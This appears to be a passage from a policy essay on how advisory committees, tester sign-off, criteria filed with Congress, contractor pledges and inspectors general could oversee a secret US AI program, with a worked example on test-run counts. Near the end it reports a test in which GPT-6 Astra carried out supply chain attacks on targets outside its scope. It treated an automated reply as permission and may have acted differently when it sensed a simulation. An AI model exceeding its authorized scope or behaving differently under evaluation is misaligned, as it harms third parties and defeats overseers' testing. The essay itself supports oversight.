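The closest program the government has started is the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025. The Energy Department is using its national laboratories' computers to build the mission's AI tools for scientific research, and the energy secretary reports to the president on the mission each year.

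On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered several departments to develop a classified process for measuring how well commercial AI models can carry out cyberattacks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement, so a company can lawfully skip the tests or release a model that did badly in them.

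The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, used to publish its assessments. In June White House officials told it to stop while they carried out the new order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. By November the center had a new name, no permanent head, and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had still not resumed publishing. Two former officials said the White House now wanted informal reports from the center's staff, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some people welcomed this because closeness to the president might bring the center money and attention, while critics feared officials would soften its findings to suit the industry.

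The companies have made promises of their own. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring its models for dangerous abilities and keeping them from hacking other systems;
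- an internal team to check that this monitoring works;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the team's and the auditor's reports.

The accord is voluntary. The signatories did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On December 3 they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

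Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). One of its vice chairs is Scott Kupor, the personnel chief who defended the new rule that lets agencies dismiss career staff at will. The Force adopted its charter on October 15, and its report to Trump is due 120 days later, around February 12, 2027. The report must cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

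The Force has also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects (Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Another vice chair, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is building a system through which companies would warn the government about breaches and hacks. The Force's first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Officials would know more about incidents through Michael's system, but everyone with authority over the Force would still answer to the president.

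Outside testers may get more access to the companies than the government has. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, testers from other organizations with standing access to its work. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The companies can still limit or end this access. In a classified program the evaluators would also need clearances, and the government decides who gets them.

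### A committee that meets in secret

Under FACA, the law on advisory committees, the head of the agency that a committee advises may close all or part of a meeting if members will discuss properly classified information. The agency head must give the reasons in writing, and the committee must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. The committee's membership must still be balanced. Under these rules, an agency could lawfully assemble a panel of cleared AI specialists and ask it to review a model's test results before anyone uses the model.

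Congress exempted committees that serve the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from the act. It also exempted any committee serving the director of national intelligence if the director determines that the committee cannot comply for reasons of national security. Clayton holds that post, so he could exempt a panel that advised his office on AI. The Force is probably exempt too, because the act does not cover groups made up wholly of federal officials. The investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part as outsiders, but a federal appeals court held in 2005 that outsiders without a vote or veto do not bring such a group under the act. The act does cover the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs.

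A secret committee can be independent, as the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission showed in October 1949. Its members, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s, so the public could not weigh his decision against the advice he received. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance, and his opposition to the bomb was among the charges against him.

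A government can thus end the access of a cleared adviser it dislikes without formally dismissing them. Dismissal is also easy. Lloyd Austin removed hundreds of members of Pentagon advisory boards in 2021, and Pete Hegseth dismissed the boards' members again in 2025. The doctors who sued over Kennedy's vaccine advisers could cite the new members' published biographies, but a plaintiff challenging a secret AI panel might not know who sat on it.

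### Testers who can withhold approval

Career reviewers at the FDA can refuse to sign approvals. A classified AI program could similarly bar its managers from giving a model access to a network or to weapons until a named tester has approved the test results in writing. Congress gave the director of the Pentagon's test office a similar power over weapons, but that office would not automatically oversee a secret AI program, because the most sensitive classified programs can be exempt from its oversight.

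No AI tester has such power today. Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models need closer attention but cannot block any of them. The president could issue an executive order giving testers the power to refuse a model the government was building, but could revoke that power the same way, so a statute would last longer.

Testers in the intelligence agencies also have weaker job protection than the FDA's scientists had in 2020. Most employees of the NSA and the CIA cannot appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. An agency can also revoke the clearance a tester needs for the job, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board may not review the reasons for such a decision. Agency heads are no safer. Trump dismissed the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025. A year later the White House forced out the head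 of the Commerce Department's testing center, a former Anthropic researcher, after only days in the job. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

Secrecy greatly weakens a threat to resign. Peter Marks's threat in 2020 depended on the public learning his reasons if he left. Someone who leaves a classified program remains bound by a secrecy agreement for life. They could explain their reasons to the congressional intelligence committees, but the public might learn only that someone had retired.

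Frances Kelsey's method of pointing to missing evidence would work better under secrecy. A cleared tester can use it too, as long as a written criterion specifies what evidence the program needs.

### Criteria filed with Congress

A program that cannot publish its criteria can file them with its congressional oversight committees before testing begins. Members and their cleared staff could then compare the eventual decision with those criteria, just as anyone could compare the FDA's decisions with its two-month rule after the agency published it in 2020.

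Congress could require a classified AI program to file its test criteria at least 30 days before testing and to report every later change before relying on it. This would combine ideas from two existing laws, neither of which requires anyone to report test criteria. The Pentagon may not start a special access program, its most tightly restricted kind of secret project, until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees. The president must approve each covert action in writing and tell the intelligence committees about any significant change to it.

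Readers can easily spot a change when they have both versions, as an unclassified example shows. The June order gives the government up to 30 days with a model. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft that Trump rejected would have allowed up to 90, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Lobbyists and reporters could therefore see what the industry had gained. If the draft had been classified, only its negotiators would have known.

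Classification cuts the number of people who can read a program's criteria from everyone to a few dozen. Members of Congress are also busy, and many lack the technical training to see why a change in a test matters. Cleared specialists from another laboratory could help them, as rival weapons laboratories do with warheads. A program could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its criteria, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the document. The code would reveal nothing about the contents, but if the document ever became public, outsiders could check whether anyone had rewritten it.

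### What a contractor's promise is worth

Private companies would probably build most of the system, so their promises matter, but those promises can change under competition. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

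Unlike the vaccine makers in 2020, Anthropic had made its promise alone. A company that stops while others continue may lose its customers and its influence over how the technology develops, without making anyone safer. That is a reasonable argument for the change, but it also means Anthropic kept its old commitment only until doing so became expensive.

The White House accord partly solves this problem because competitors signed it together. But the accord does not commit them to stop for any particular test result. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings could produce such a commitment, though plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. The companies and the White House left legislation for later, agreeing only that it might make sense "over time".

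A classified contract would weaken the promise further. Pfizer had customers all over the world in 2020, but an AI contractor's only customer would be the government, which would want the system quickly. The two sides could make a safety promise a contract term that a court could enforce, but they could also agree to waive it without anyone outside knowing. If the government gave the project the priority rating that the commission recommended, the contractor would have even less freedom to delay.

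The accord's outside checks would also need changes. An external auditor would need a clearance to examine classified work. Companies with secret contracts often have directors without clearances, and federal security rules require the companies to keep classified information from those directors. A board committee might then be responsible for controls whose results its members could not read.

### Inspectors general in place of reporters

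The FDA officials who told newspapers about the blocked vaccine guidance risked their careers, and someone who gives a reporter classified test results also risks prison. Each major agency has an inspector general, who investigates waste and wrongdoing inside it. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies lawfully send classified complaints to Congress through that office.

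The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a flagrant abuse or a violation of law in an intelligence activity. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may contact the committees directly after telling the agency head and following instructions for doing so securely.

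This route was tested in 2019 by a complaint about Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after taking advice from the Justice Department. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, newspapers reported the story, and Congress received the document weeks after the deadline. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. Congress has since made inspectors general the sole judges of whether a complaint is urgent, so a director could no longer lawfully withhold one by arguing that it isn't.

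Presidents can still remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had acted unlawfully but did not reinstate them. Intelligence employees cannot turn to the Office of Special Counsel, which took Rick Bright's complaint in 2020. The law forbids retaliation, including revoking clearances, against people who use the approved channels, but executive branch officials decide most of those cases.

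Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. People with access to a document can formally challenge its classification, and a panel from several agencies hears appeals.

It is hard to prove that an official kept a report secret to avoid embarrassment. A report on a failed AI test would embarrass the program, but it might also describe a weakness that an enemy could use, and the official could honestly cite that weakness as the reason for secrecy. Judges seldom check such claims. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of men killed in a B-29 bomber crash because the report might have revealed secret equipment. The justices did not read it. The report became public decades later and contained little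 about the equipment and a good deal about poor maintenance.

### How much of each buffer carries over

The power to refuse and the written criterion would carry over best to a classified program, because only a few people need to read the documents involved and Congress has already enacted similar rules for weapons and covert action. Company pledges are the least suitable, since companies keep them mostly out of fear of public embarrassment.

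| Buffer | Closest classified form | Legal basis now | What secrecy removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | Cleared experts in closed session | FACA, with exemptions for the intelligence agencies | Public data and votes; advisers the government cannot silence by revoking a clearance |
| Career authority | Testers whose written approval a program needs | None for AI; the law on weapons testing is a model | For most intelligence staff, an outside appeal against dismissal; a public resignation |
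| Published criteria and data | Criteria filed with Congress before testing, with notice of changes | None for AI; the laws on special access programs and covert action are models | Comparison by anyone outside a few committees |
| Company pledge | A safety term in the contract | Contract law, which lets the parties waive the term | Embarrassment for breaking it; much of the freedom to walk away |
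| Press | Inspectors general and protected disclosure to Congress | The inspector general laws and the 1998 whistleblower act | Public exposure, and the pressure that comes with it |

### Cutting a test from 300 runs to 100

Suppose a classified program will let its AI agents work on a government network only if they take no out-of-scope action in 300 test runs. An out-of-scope action is anything beyond what the instructions allow, such as attacking a computer that the agents had permission only to read. If the agents take no such action in *n* independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 runs. The same rule applied to rare side effects in the vaccine trials.

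The rule comes from the chance that a flawed agent passes by luck. An agent that misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* runs cleanly. If it misbehaves in 1% of runs, its chance of getting through 300 runs cleanly is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Suppose that, a week before a deadline, the program's leaders ask for only 100 runs. The limit rises to 3%. The criterion would still allow no out-of-scope actions, and the test report would still show zero failures, but flawed agents would pass far more often.

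| True rate of misbehavior | Chance of passing 300 runs | Chance of passing 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 61% |
| 1% | 5% | 37% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 3% | 0.01% | 5% |

An agent that goes out of scope in 2% of runs would pass more than one time in eight, up from about one in 400. If the government then gave that agent 10,000 tasks, it would go out of scope in about 200. Letting testers start again after a failure also makes passing more likely. Over five attempts of 100 runs each, the same agent, unchanged, would pass at least once about half the time. The criterion therefore has to count every run, including those from abandoned attempts.

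The testers, their director, the program's managers and any of the contractor's engineers who helped run the tests would know about the request. The contractor's auditor would know only with a clearance, and Congress only if the program had filed the 300-run criterion and had a duty to report changes.

Very few of these people could refuse. If the rules required the test director's signature, the director could withhold it, and the leaders would have to back down or find a replacement. Without such a rule, the director could only object. The contractor could decline to hand over the model, but it would risk losing its contract and could not explain its decision to the public.

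A tester who thought it was dangerous to cut the requirement from 300 clean runs to 100 could go to the inspector general. The program's leaders would reply that 100 runs are enough and point out that the 1998 act excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". That reply might succeed if no document had set the number at 300. But if a statute required the program to file its criterion and report changes, an unreported cut would break the law, which the act counts as an urgent concern. The inspector general would only have to compare the filed criterion with the test report.

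The committees might still accept a 3% limit. They could also question the leaders in closed session or withhold money until the program completed the other 200 runs.

### What a published result adds

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes many of its findings. In September 2026 it reported that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the scope of the test, tampering with software that other people would then install. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

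A failure that common would show up in 100 runs as surely as in 300. To approve such a model, leaders would have to argue about what counts as a failure, and they could draw on the published account to do so. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the question. A lenient official could record those runs as authorized. Anyone can dispute that reading of the British result because the account is public, but in a secret program only a few colleagues could object.

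Outsiders can also judge how far to trust the number. The institute warned that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, and noted that OpenAI's usual safeguards are meant to block such attacks. The warning about simulation also applies to the 300-run test, whose bound on misbehavior holds only in conditions like those of the test.

Publishing test results helps people who have no part in the decision. In December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the results to urge organizations to fix weaknesses within hours and take old systems offline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Under the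 American order, officials may share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a hospital or water company has no right to see them.

The British institute cannot block a release either. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3, more than three weeks before the institute published its finding.

### The case for secrecy and speed

Clayton argued for speed in an interview quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, because adversaries would pose greater dangers and the country would be less able to deal with them. Sacks has warned that overzealous testing, whoever runs it, could slow the technology down. If a rival state is months from a system that can disable power grids, a few weeks of extra tests could do more harm than they prevent.

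The case for secrecy is at least as strong. Test tasks may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed. Developers may also train their models on published tests, deliberately or not, and the scores then mean little. Government testers can use classified knowledge of real attacks to build better tests. Officials may also be more candid in private, as GAO's experts noted.

These are good reasons to hide the tasks, the methods and the details of any weakness. They rarely justify hiding how many runs a model must pass or whether it passed. An adversary would gain very little from learning that an American system had completed 300 runs without a failure. But an adversary could learn from a bad result that the system is easy to misdirect, so officials may have to keep that result secret and show it only to Congress.

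The argument from speed also depends on the first country with the system being able to control it. An agent that attacks targets outside its instructions could damage its owner's networks before any rival's, so a country needs tests like the 300 runs to win such a race.

The extra runs may take less time than leaders expect. A program can run many simulations at once, so most of the delay would come from limited computing capacity and the time staff need to read the records. Leaders of a secret program would have fewer outsiders to correct them if they blamed a safety rule for a delay it didn't cause, as the White House did with the two-month rule.

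Sometimes the emergency will be real and the lower standard will be the right choice. A president could lawfully make that choice and record it in an hour. The leader who wants 100 runs can sign a memo stating the new 3% limit and the reason for accepting it, and the program can send the memo to the committees the same day.
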